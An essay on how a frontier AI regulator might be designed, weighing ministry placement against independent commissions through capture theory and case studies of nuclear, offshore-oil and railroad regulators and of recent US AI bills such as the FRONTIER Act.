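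A government that sincerely promises to block dangerous models may still give way when one arrives, because by then the developer has spent the money, an election may be near and a foreign rival may be about to release something similar. Suppose safety work on a model costs $500 million, and a blocked release would cost the developer $2 billion. A developer with no other reason to be careful would do the work only if skipping it meant more than a 25% chance of a block. If the minister would give way nine times in ten, that chance is 10%, and the developer skips the work. An official who does not depend on the next election could make the threat more believable.

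Independence can also help a policy survive a change of government. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A statute and a commission with staggered terms would have changed more slowly. They would also make a bad policy slower to fix, which is a drawback when the technology changes every few months.

Independence can protect companies as well as the public. A minister who controls model releases can favour a friendly developer or punish a critical one. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Whoever was right, a cabinet department with power over releases would be run by a colleague of the official who imposed the label. Companies that want lenient treatment may therefore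 still prefer an independent regulator, although after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress probably cannot stop the president from firing its head at will.

The last argument concerns a ministry's dual mandate to promote AI growth and keep AI safe. People judge such a ministry by investment, jobs and new data centres, which they can count every quarter, but no statistic records a catastrophe that its safety officials prevented.

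### How industry can use either arrangement

When a ministry is responsible for both safety and the industry's growth, companies can persuade the growth officials to argue their case within the ministry, without having to persuade the safety officials themselves. The minister settles the disagreement between the two groups, often without a public record, and can honestly describe the result as a balance between two legitimate duties. Outsiders would struggle to show capture, because the minister is legally required to pursue the industry's growth.

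Moving the regulator out of the ministry removes this route only if the growth duty stays with the ministry, and British regulators show that it may not. Many of them are formally independent, but statute still requires them to consider economic growth. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, opposing a single AI regulator and arguing that existing regulators should balance AI principles against "their existing duties on growth and innovation".

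An isolated agency has a different weakness. Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, argued that independence from politicians made American commissions dependent on industry. In his account, the commissions lost public attention as they aged, and their distance from the president left them without political support, so only the regulated firms still paid attention to them every day.

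The Federal Trade Commission's leaders had some protection from the president, but in 1980 this did not protect the agency from Congress. The commission had proposed restrictions on television advertising aimed at children, and food companies, broadcasters and advertisers took their objections to Congress. Congress briefly let the commission's funding lapse, then barred it from using its power over unfair practices to regulate children's advertising by rule. Frontier developers could lobby Congress against an AI commission in the same way, and the commission would have few natural allies unless safety groups, insurers or other businesses took a lasting interest in its work.

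### What the proposals would create

Sunstein wants five commissioners because a group would deliberate more than a single head would and bring more perspectives to the top of the agency. He thinks independence would reduce political pressure, though he acknowledges counterarguments. Both his proposal and Khanna's are modeled on nuclear regulation.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the model of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He would require outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Either a government agency or private evaluators authorised by the government could do the testing. The government could block or reverse a release, but only over those risks and with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".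 The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a related plan to rate evaluators and assign them to developers, so that companies cannot choose the most lenient one.

The FAA is not independent in the sense used here. Congress created it as a separate agency in 1958 and moved it into the new Department of Transportation in 1967. The president can remove its administrator before the five-year term ends. So the aviation model supports putting a specialised regulator inside a ministry, which fits Anthropic's choice of the Commerce Department in its draft law.

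Congress can also narrow an agency's dual mandate without moving the agency. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's mandate. The change did not reduce the FAA's reliance on manufacturers' engineers, which drew wide criticism after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Representatives Trahan and Obernolte released in June 2026, also placed the regulator inside a ministry. Its first title included a section on CAISI. FedScoop reported that the centre would evaluate systems and write voluntary guidelines for developers. The centre would also have had regulatory duties. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the centre's director, appointed by the commerce secretary, would have held broadly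 the same responsibilities that a later bill gave to a new under secretary.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the whole draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its writers split it into 11 bills. The safety rules for the largest developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

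The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give most of the regulatory work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". This official would write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, receive incident reports and license the private organisations that assess the largest developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the quoted clause is the only text in the bill that establishes the office. Unlike every other under secretary of commerce, this one would not be confirmed by the Senate. The bill also authorises neither funding nor higher pay for technical experts, although the June draft had given CAISI both.

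A poorly funded office would still have to issue its main regulations within 180 days. Officials short of time and expertise would probably borrow from the safety plans that developers have already written, so companies could shape the rules without lobbying. The testers who might help these officials could also work in another part of the department, because a bill before the House Science Committee (2026) would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation under a different under secretary, who is responsible for standards and innovation.

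Two details of the FRONTIER Act would tilt later decisions towards less regulation. The first is its definition of a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a number the under secretary may raise but not lower. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold, the model would not be covered, and only Congress could change the definition to cover it. The under secretary must consider advances in efficiency when setting the threshold, but may not lower it, which would be the most obvious response to them.

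The second detail is the standard for acceptable safety, which a developer meets if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Many regulators compare costs and benefits, and a rule that ignored benefits could block valuable models over trivial dangers. But developers know the most about the benefits and have a strong incentive to estimate them generously. The standard therefore brings part of the promotional mandate into the safety assessment.

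The bill does more to limit political favouritism. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend a model provisionally for up to 45 days and then, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, for 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding. A developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

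These would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent improvised interventions like the two that Axios described in the summer of 2026. But if the secretary refused to act, no other federal official could do so on the same grounds, and the bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. MeriTalk reports that Senator Cantwell's framework, which also relies on a Commerce Department agency for standards, would require independent audits before developers released covered models, so that check would not depend on the secretary finding an emergency.

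In Britain, by contrast, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of Parliament, called in September 2026 for a single independent oversight body, established by statute, that could set codes of practice and punish violations (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, add that the proposed body could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones.

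They also raise the main practical objection, that one body may not know enough about medicine, law and every other field that uses AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counted at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reported that one of them, the Information Commissioner's Office, told the committee it did not consider AI's privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation". The objection is stronger for hospital software than for frontier models. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack does not depend on which industry buys it, so a specialist frontier regulator could leave most uses of AI to the existing bodies.

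The Open Rights Group wants an AI watchdog that is independent of government and industry and accountable to Parliament, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). Britain has no equivalent of *Slaughter* to prevent such a body, but the government has shown little enthusiasm for one. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the government's deadline for answering the committee passed without any commitments.

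A regulator placed in a ministry temporarily may end up staying there. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, argues that new institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that governments facing a surprise often use whatever institution they already have. A government that starts with a ministry to save time should therefore decide early when and how it would move the regulator out.

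### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission stood outside the executive departments, but it still had the conflict that critics of ministries worry about, between promoting an industry and regulating it. Its five members had protection from removal, and from 1954 the law required the commission both to encourage private nuclear power and to keep it safe. The United States did not have a nuclear regulator without this dual mandate until much later. In 1965 the commission chose not to publish an updated study of the damage a reactor accident could do, which gave worse estimates than the original. The public did not see the update until 1973.

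Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and safety went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also had five members protected from dismissal without cause. The mandate changed much more than the people or the regulations. Most of the regulatory staff moved to the new commission and kept their existing rules, and William Anders, a former member of the old commission, became the first chairman.

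In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the regulator still showed signs of the old promotional attitude. It had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety and had concentrated on licensing new plants at the expense of supervising existing ones. Stronger rules on emergency planning and operator training came after the accident, and in 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation. The separation may have made these reforms easier, but it had not produced them in the four years before the accident.

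Kemeny's commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with one administrator whom the president could dismiss, because it thought the existing body lacked leadership and clear responsibility. President Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more authority. This is a reason for caution about using Sunstein's multimember design for AI, since a group that deliberates well in ordinary times may manage an emergency badly.

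Since 2025 the White House has taken back much of the control that the 1974 law denied it. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules for White House review. In May he told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and plan staff cuts. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause.

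Another order from May 2025 partly undid the separation, so that a department that promotes nuclear power was again judging the safety of new commercial designs. The order expanded the use of the Department of Energy's own authority to approve test reactors outside the commission's normal licensing, and set a goal of three working reactors by July 4, 2026. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety directives for the programme and shared them with reactor companies before the public could see them.

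None of this proves that the new reactors are unsafe or that the industry captured the commission. Members of both parties had complained for years about slow licensing, and in 2024 Congress told the commission to consider the benefits of nuclear power. But political pressure and commercial interests now favored the same outcome, and the commission's formal independence gave it little protection against the two together.

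### Japan after Fukushima

Japan provides the clearest test of moving a regulator out of a ministry that promotes the industry it regulates. Until 2012 its nuclear safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials routinely moved between regulating and promoting nuclear power during their careers. In July 2011 Chubu Electric disclosed that the safety agency had asked it to arrange for local people to ask questions favourable to nuclear power at a public meeting in 2007.

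The Japanese parliament set up its own investigation after the tsunami of March 2011 caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, held more than 900 hours of hearings, interviewed over 1,100 people and called the accident "man-made". The regulators and the plant's owner, Tepco, had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all power at the site, but the regulators had not made the company act. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco, and concluded that the industry had captured its regulators because the companies had more expertise.

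Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, is attached to the Ministry of the Environment, but its five commissioners make their own decisions, serve five-year terms and are appointed with parliament's approval. A government can therefore attach a regulator to a ministry and keep it independent by choosing a ministry that has no duty to promote the industry and giving the regulator its own legal powers.

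Most of the authority's first officials came from the bodies it replaced, as they had in America. An official who expects to return to the industry ministry has a reason not to upset it. Japan tried to remove that incentive with a no-return rule, which bars staff from moving back to government offices that promote nuclear power, subject to exceptions during the first five years. The rule does not stop ministry officials from joining the authority, and in 2022 former industry ministry officials held the top three posts in the authority's secretariat.

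The rules changed sharply in July 2013, when new standards covered severe accidents, earthquakes and tsunamis at existing plants as well as new ones. None of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident ran from September 2013 to August 2015. In 2021 the authority barred Tepco from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and kept the ban for more than two years. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor restart for the first time under the new standards, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath Tsuruga 2.

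Public anger, local governments and court cases also kept reactors closed, so the new authority was not solely responsible. But it could apply new standards to old plants and kept using that power for a decade, which is better evidence for separation than anything in the American commission's first years.

The industry ministry has since regained one important power, deciding how long reactors may operate. After 2012 the safety law limited reactors to 40 years, with one possible extension of 20. A 2023 law moved the limit into the ministry's electricity legislation and let operators exclude some periods of shutdown from the count, so that reactors could run past 60 years. The authority still checks the safety of ageing plants. Its commissioners approved the new inspection system by four votes to one, with the geologist Akira Ishiwatari objecting that no new safety knowledge justified the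 change. The new operating limits took effect in June 2025.

Even after separation, the authority still depended on companies' data. In January 2026 it halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected earthquake data improperly. A frontier AI regulator with full legal independence would have the same problem if developers ran most of the tests.

### The Minerals Management Service

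The third separation took place entirely inside a ministry. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced safety rules on their platforms. In the Gulf of Mexico it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history.

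Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service broken up. By October 2011 one bureau handled leasing, another handled safety and a separate office collected the money. Both bureaus still reported to the same assistant secretary. The presidential commission on the spill had recommended that the department house a more independent safety authority, whose head would have a fixed term and technical qualifications, but Congress did not create it.

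The department hired more inspectors, and Congress allowed higher pay for some engineers and geologists because oil companies paid so much more. Inspectors could not work on cases involving a company that had employed them in the previous two years. Within six months of the explosion, the department required companies to run formal safety management systems, which the industry had long wanted to keep voluntary.

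Enforcement changed less. The maximum fine, which the law ties to inflation, rose from $35,000 to $40,000 a day for each violation, which is little for a company that pays hundreds of thousands of dollars a day to rent a deepwater rig. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau still relied on investigation policies from before the disaster.

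The safety rules then changed with the presidency. The Obama administration issued a major rule on controlling wells in 2016, the first Trump administration relaxed it in 2019 and the Biden administration restored parts of it in 2023. In April 2025 the department let companies combine production from layers of some deep Gulf reservoirs that differ in pressure by up to 1,500 pounds per square inch, where the limit had been 200. It presented the change as a way to raise output. The change may be technically sound, but the announcement shows that the separate safety bureau was still part of a department with production targets. A secretary's order created the split, so a later secretary can reverse it without asking Congress.

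### What comparisons between countries show

Case studies of famous disasters leave out the regulators that did their job without attracting attention, so political scientists have tried to correct for this by comparing many agencies. Most of them use an index from Gilardi (2002), *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies*. It scores an agency on 21 legal features in five groups: the status of its head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over money and staff, and its powers. Averaging the scores within each group, and then across the groups, gives a number from 0 (no independence) to 1 (complete independence). On the item for the head's term of office, for example, an agency scores 1 if the term is longer than eight years and 0 if it isn't fixed.

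The index measures independence from politicians, and it can give agencies higher scores for ties to industry. An agency funded by fees from regulated firms scores higher on funding than one that depends on the government's budget. An AI regulator could therefore score as very independent even if developers paid for all of its work.

Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, examined whether legal independence produces actual independence in Western European agencies. They used the appointment of chief executives as a sign of political control. Agencies with more legal independence had more actual independence, as did agencies in countries with a stronger rule of law and more political actors able to block change. This supports writing protections into statute, though a chief executive free of political control may still be close to the industry.

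Other studies are less encouraging. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik 2016) examined about 700 senior appointments at roughly 100 agencies in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. Governments were more likely to appoint people with ties to their own parties when the agency had more legal independence, presumably because they could not control appointees afterwards. *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (Maggetti 2007) compared 16 agencies, counting independence from regulated firms as well as from politicians, and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

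Independent agencies may nonetheless make better decisions. Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, used expert assessments to compare the work of competition authorities in 30 developed countries. They found that authorities with more formal political independence did better, but found no comparable effect from formal accountability. Independence may not be the cause, because countries that give it to regulators may also have better courts and universities. Experts who practise before competition authorities may also value different things from the public.

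*The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) comes closest to studying the dual mandate. It covers telephone companies in the 15 countries then in the European Union from 1997 to 2003. Regulators decided how much the former monopoly could charge new rivals for connecting calls to its customers. Charges were higher where the state owned more of the former monopoly, which suggests that governments used their influence to protect their investment. The effect of state ownership was smaller where regulators had more independence from government.

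This finding applies to AI wherever a government has a stake in a developer's success. The stake could be political, if ministers have promised a national AI champion, or financial. The American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and a similar holding in a frontier developer would create the conflict that Edwards and Waverman measured.

In other respects economic regulation is a poor guide to safety regulation. Telephone regulators set prices often, and researchers can compare those prices across countries. Severe accidents are so rare that a lax safety regulator can look successful for decades. The commitment problem also differs. A company that has paid for a telephone network fears that politicians will later force its prices down, so it may welcome an independent regulator. With safety, the public needs protection from a government that might let a dangerous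 product through, and the company may prefer to be regulated by a minister.

Gilardi's later work on 17 West European countries fits this difference. Governments gave regulators of food, medicines and the environment less formal independence than regulators of telecoms, electricity and finance, where they had investors to reassure. Researchers therefore have few highly independent safety regulators to study, and the favourable results on decision quality come from a field where mistakes usually cause financial losses and later decisions can often correct them.

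## How do close ties with an industry change a regulator's decisions?

The best-known early study of an independent regulator's reliance on its industry is about the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads. By 1952 the ICC was the only important federal transport agency completely independent of the executive branch. It had long had a reputation for honesty and expertise, so bribery probably doesn't explain its reliance on the railroads.

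### Dependence on the industry's support

In *The Marasmus of the ICC*, the political scientist Huntington (1952) started from the premise that an agency must have more political support than opposition, or it will lose its budget, its powers or its existence. He used "marasmus", a medical term for wasting away, to describe the decline of an agency that fails to replace its supporters as they lose strength.

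The ICC's first supporters were farmers and businesses that shipped goods by rail and had faced high and discriminatory charges. With President Theodore Roosevelt's help, they won the commission the power to set maximum rates in 1906. For the next decade it mostly refused the railroads' requests for general increases. Once the commission had ended the worst abuses, shippers lost interest in it. Farmers lost influence as cities grew, and the presidents of the 1920s did not much want strict regulation. The railroads had meanwhile accepted the commission, which increasingly needed their cooperation to do its work and turned to them for support.

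Railroad support helped the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) keep its independence in 1950, when President Truman sent Congress similar plans to reorganise several commissions. Each plan gave more authority to a chairman he would appoint. Railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the Senate hearings in defence of the ICC's independence, and the Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13. It let the plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission go ahead.

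Huntington used freight rates to estimate what the railroads got in return for their support. On an index where 1913 equals 100, freight rates were at about 165 in the late 1920s and wholesale prices were at about 140. Between 1929 and 1932, wholesale prices fell by more than 30%, while freight rates rose slightly. Huntington called the gap a "graphic measure of the price of railroad support".

The gap probably exaggerates the commission's favouritism. In 1920 Congress had told it to set rates that would earn the railroads a fair return on their capital, so Congress was responsible for part of the increase. Rates in 1913 may also have been too low, as writers sympathetic to the railroads argued. By 1950, after several years of rapid inflation, the two indexes were almost level.

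The commission's treatment of trucking companies is better evidence. In 1932 it reported that there was "substantially no demand" for rules to protect shippers from excessive trucking charges. The demand for regulation came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted the government to set minimum charges for their new competitors. The commission endorsed trucking regulation that year, and Congress passed it in 1935 over the objections of farm organisations and most industrial shippers.

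OpenAI's request for more money for CAISI resembles the railroads' support for the ICC, though one request does not make a lasting clientele tie.

Huntington proposed ending the ICC's independence because he thought an agency that served one industry had lost the justification for it. He wanted separate commissions for rail, road and water transport, all inside the Commerce Department and under the secretary's general guidance. In a 1953 exchange, *The ICC Re-Examined*, Huntington pointed out that Williams, a critic of the plan, had not defended the existing commission either. But Huntington's plan for ending the clientele tie would have created a dual mandate, because it deliberately combined the promotion and regulation of transport. Congress abolished the ICC at the end of 1995.

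Bernstein's 1955 book generalized the history of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) into a life cycle for regulatory commissions. In gestation, a long political fight, sometimes of twenty years or more, produces a compromise statute. In youth, the commission is energetic but inexperienced, and it faces companies with better lawyers. In maturity, as public attention fades, it follows its own precedents and avoids conflict with the industry. In old age, it protects the industry's status quo until a scandal or crisis starts the cycle again.

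Some regulators do not grow closer to industry as they age. The Federal Trade Commission became much more aggressive in the 1970s, when it was about sixty years old, after the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others attacked its passivity. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines from its earliest years. Age therefore matters less than attention from outside the industry, which an AI regulator could lose within a few years of the incident that prompted its creation.

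### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that regulators followed any single pattern. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he argued that the politics of a policy depend on whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. People usually organise only when each of them has a lot at stake.

| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's term | American example |
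|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Social Security |
| Many | A few | Client politics | Limits on new airlines |
| A few | A few others | Interest-group politics | Labour law, with unions against employers |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Car safety rules of the 1960s |

Capture is easiest in client politics, because the beneficiaries organise while the people who pay barely notice. Entrepreneurial politics needs someone like Ralph Nader, who made car safety a national issue, to mobilise people who each have little at stake. The regulator's difficulties begin later, when the public has lost interest but the companies that bear the costs still care about the issue.

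Frontier AI safety rules look entrepreneurial, in that a few developers would bear the burden of tests and delays while everyone would get a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly worried about the kind of capture this pattern implies, which produces weak rules or none. One expert cited industry attempts to broaden the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its computing thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced.

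This placement is disputed because people disagree about who would bear the burden of regulation. Critics who expect that only the largest developers could afford a licence see client politics, in which customers face higher prices and less choice. If smaller developers and makers of open models organised against the large companies, it would become interest-group politics. If strict rules delayed new medicines or slowed economic growth, the burden would fall on almost everyone, which would make the politics majoritarian. Different parts of one statute can also belong in different rows. A duty to report incidents mainly burdens the developers, while a licensing rule in the same law might protect them from competition.

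### Regulation as something industries acquire

Economists first analyzed capture as a market. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article became the standard reference for "regulatory capture" although it never used the phrase.

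In Stigler's account, an industry can seek four things from government: money, barriers against new competitors, action against substitute products, and fixed prices. Money is often the least attractive because new firms will enter the industry to share it. By his figures, limits on oil imports cost American consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But existing refiners would have had to share that cash with every new refiner.

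The industry gives politicians votes and resources, including campaign contributions and jobs for party workers, in return for favourable policy. Most voters lose too little from any one policy to make studying it worthwhile. Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups organise more easily than large ones (ProMarket, 2021).

His main test used American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were trying to hold back competition from trucking. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, trucks that competed with the railroad by serving two or more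 stations could carry only 7,000 pounds, while those that served a single station could carry 14,000.

His second test, on when states began licensing occupations such as barbers and nurses, gave much weaker results. Over half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

An essay in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims". Posner's *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) considered the economists' version of capture the most promising, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence for it. Stigler's tests also concern competition and entry, which are not a safety regulator's main purpose.

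His practical conclusion does apply to safety. He thought that denouncing the ICC for favouring railroads made as much sense as denouncing a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, reformers would have to change the commission's political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the railroads, because better-intentioned commissioners would not change much.

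### Why the industry rarely gets everything

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a model and reached a less extreme conclusion. His regulator wants as much political support as possible and can get it from both the public and the industry. Peltzman wrote the model for a regulated price, but the same reasoning works for the stringency of a safety rule, s. Let π(s) be the industry's profit at that stringency, and M the regulator's total support, which depends on both s and π. If the regulator settles on a moderate level of stringency, that level satisfies

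M_s + M_π · π′(s) = 0

M_s is the support the regulator gains by making the rule slightly stricter, with profits held constant. M_π is the support it gains when the industry earns one more dollar. π′(s) is the change in profit when the rule becomes slightly stricter, and it is negative once the rule is stricter than the industry would like. The sum in the equation is then the public support gained by tightening the rule minus the industry support lost. The regulator gains by tightening the rule when the sum is positive and by loosening it when the sum is negative, so it settles where the sum is zero.

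Suppose the regulator starts at the stringency that maximizes the industry's profit. At that point π′(s) is zero, so a very small tightening costs the industry almost nothing and only M_s remains. As long as the public cares at all, M_s is positive and the regulator gains by tightening the rule. It therefore ends up stricter than the industry would choose. By the same reasoning, it ends up less strict than the public wants, unless the industry's support is worth nothing to it.

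In an invented example, the industry's profit is 100 − (s − 2)², where s is stringency, so profit is highest at a stringency of 2. Each unit of profit brings the regulator one unit of support, and each unit of stringency brings six from the public. The equation becomes 6 − 2(s − 2) = 0, and the regulator chooses 5. If the public loses interest and each unit of stringency brings only two units of support, the regulator chooses 3, even if its staff, its contacts with companies and the industry's lobbying have not changed.

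The result depends on the industry preferring some regulation to none. That could be true in AI if credible testing reassured customers. But if even the first test is expensive and developers earn most with no rule, their profits fall as soon as regulation begins (π′(0) < 0). The regulator may then choose the industry's preferred outcome, no regulation, even though the public would have welcomed a rule.

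Peltzman also expected regulation to favour producers in depressions and consumers in booms, because the regulator spreads each side's gains and losses across both. An AI downturn could therefore weaken safety rules even if developers lobbied no harder. He warned against treating profits as proof of capture, since a regulator can allow both higher profits and lower prices when demand grows or costs fall.

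In later work, Peltzman accepted that a rule may benefit the public and still reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples: large companies can bear the costs of American drug approval more easily than small ones, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to leave the market. Rules for AI could likewise favour the largest developers, even if none of them asked for this.

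### Paying for silence

In Stigler's and Peltzman's models, politicians and regulators respond to support. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) examines an agency that knows something its legislature doesn't, which the earlier models leave out. In the 1991 model, a legislature sets policy, an agency investigates a firm, and the firm knows more about itself than either of them. The agency sometimes finds hard evidence about the firm, which it can disclose or hide but cannot invent. If the agency reports nothing, the legislature can't tell whether it found nothing or is hiding something.

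In the original model, the evidence is about the firm's costs. A firm with low costs wants the legislature to believe they are high, because it can then keep the difference between the assumed and actual costs. In AI, the evidence could be a test result that would delay the release of a profitable AI model.

The firm will spend up to its whole stake to keep the evidence hidden. But officials receive less than the firm spends, because bribery is illegal and legal favours, such as a future job, can cost the firm more than they are worth to the official. If λ is the extra cost of passing one dollar of benefit to an official, the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to do it. The most it can offer is therefore its stake divided by (1 + λ), and the legislature prevents silence only if it rewards disclosure by at least as much:

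reward ≥ stake / (1 + λ)

Suppose a damaging test result would cost a developer $500 million, and λ is 99, so that the developer has to spend $100 to give an official $1 of benefit. The reward for disclosure must then be at least $500 million divided by 100, or $5 million. That is roughly twenty years' salary for a member of the American cabinet, who earns about $250,000 a year. A reward of $250,000 would be enough only if the developer had to spend $2,000 for every dollar of benefit, or if the test result would cost it only $25 million.

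This model assumes that officials care only about their own gain. Real officials may disclose evidence because they are honest or proud of their work, in which case a smaller reward is enough. The calculation still shows that public salaries alone offer little protection when one result is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, even if nearly all the value is lost in passing benefits to officials.

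Laffont and Tirole conclude that legislatures should respond by reducing what interest groups have at stake in regulation. For a utility, this means a contract that reimburses more of its actual costs. The utility then gains less by hiding how efficient it is, but it also has less reason to become more efficient. A comparable step for AI might be testing models throughout their development, when a bad result would mean more safety work instead of a cancelled launch.

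*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* also rejects Stigler's idea that the group willing to pay the most captures the regulator. In its model, an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation where the industry knows much more than the legislature. A rich industry with a familiar technology could therefore have less influence than a poorer one whose products only its own engineers understand.

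### Influence without an exchange

An official who hopes to work for a developer may become lenient before anyone has offered a job. But the same ambition can also make an official stricter, because a company might want to hire an examiner who has shown her skill by enforcing difficult rules well. Either effect could be larger in theory, so researchers have tried to measure them using officials' careers and decisions.

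Repeated contact can influence even officials who have no plans to leave government. A government tester may speak to a developer's engineers every week and never meet anyone who would suffer if the model proved dangerous. The tester learns how much work a delay would waste, and will need the same engineers' help with the next model. In *The Forest Ranger* (1960), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman described a similar concern at the US Forest Service, which moved rangers frequently between districts partly so that they would not come to identify with local people who used the forests.

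The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea of cultural capture in "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis", a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book on preventing capture. He described three channels: identity, status and relationships. Officials favour people they regard as members of their own group, so a regulator who thinks of herself first as an AI researcher may favour other AI researchers. They also defer to people they consider more successful or more intelligent, and give more weight to the views of people they know. All three channels matter most when the evidence is complicated, because officials then have to decide partly by whom they trust.

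Kwak was writing about banking in the years before the 2008 crisis. Congress gave the Federal Reserve power in 1994 to ban abusive mortgage lending, but the Fed did not issue broad rules under it until 2008. Its leaders did not obviously stand to gain financially from waiting. But Alan Greenspan, the chairman for most of that period, had distrusted regulation for decades before he took the job, so the delay could reflect his own convictions and owe little to bankers' influence. Cultural capture is hard to prove because an official who has absorbed the industry's outlook will make the same decisions as one who reached the same view alone.

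Paying for disclosure does nothing to counter influence that shapes what officials sincerely believe. An official who thinks a worrying test result is harmless isn't hiding anything, and a $5 million reward would not change how she reads it.

### When closeness improves compliance

Close contact can also make companies safer. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described regulation as a repeated game. In each round, a company can comply in good faith or try to evade the rules, and the regulator can be flexible or apply every rule literally. Each would be tempted to take advantage of the other if they met only once, but repeated meetings allow the regulator to begin by cooperating, punish a company that cheats, and cooperate again once the company complies.

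Ayres and Braithwaite arranged a regulator's responses in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the bottom, where most cases should end. Warnings, fines and criminal prosecution come next, and suspension and loss of the company's licence are at the top. The regulator should rarely need the severe penalties, but persuasion works better when the company knows they are available.

Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found some support for this approach in *Trust and Compliance* (1994), a study of Australian nursing homes. Homes whose managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy complied better at later inspections. The inspectors may have recognised which homes would have improved anyway, so the study does not prove that trust caused the improvement.

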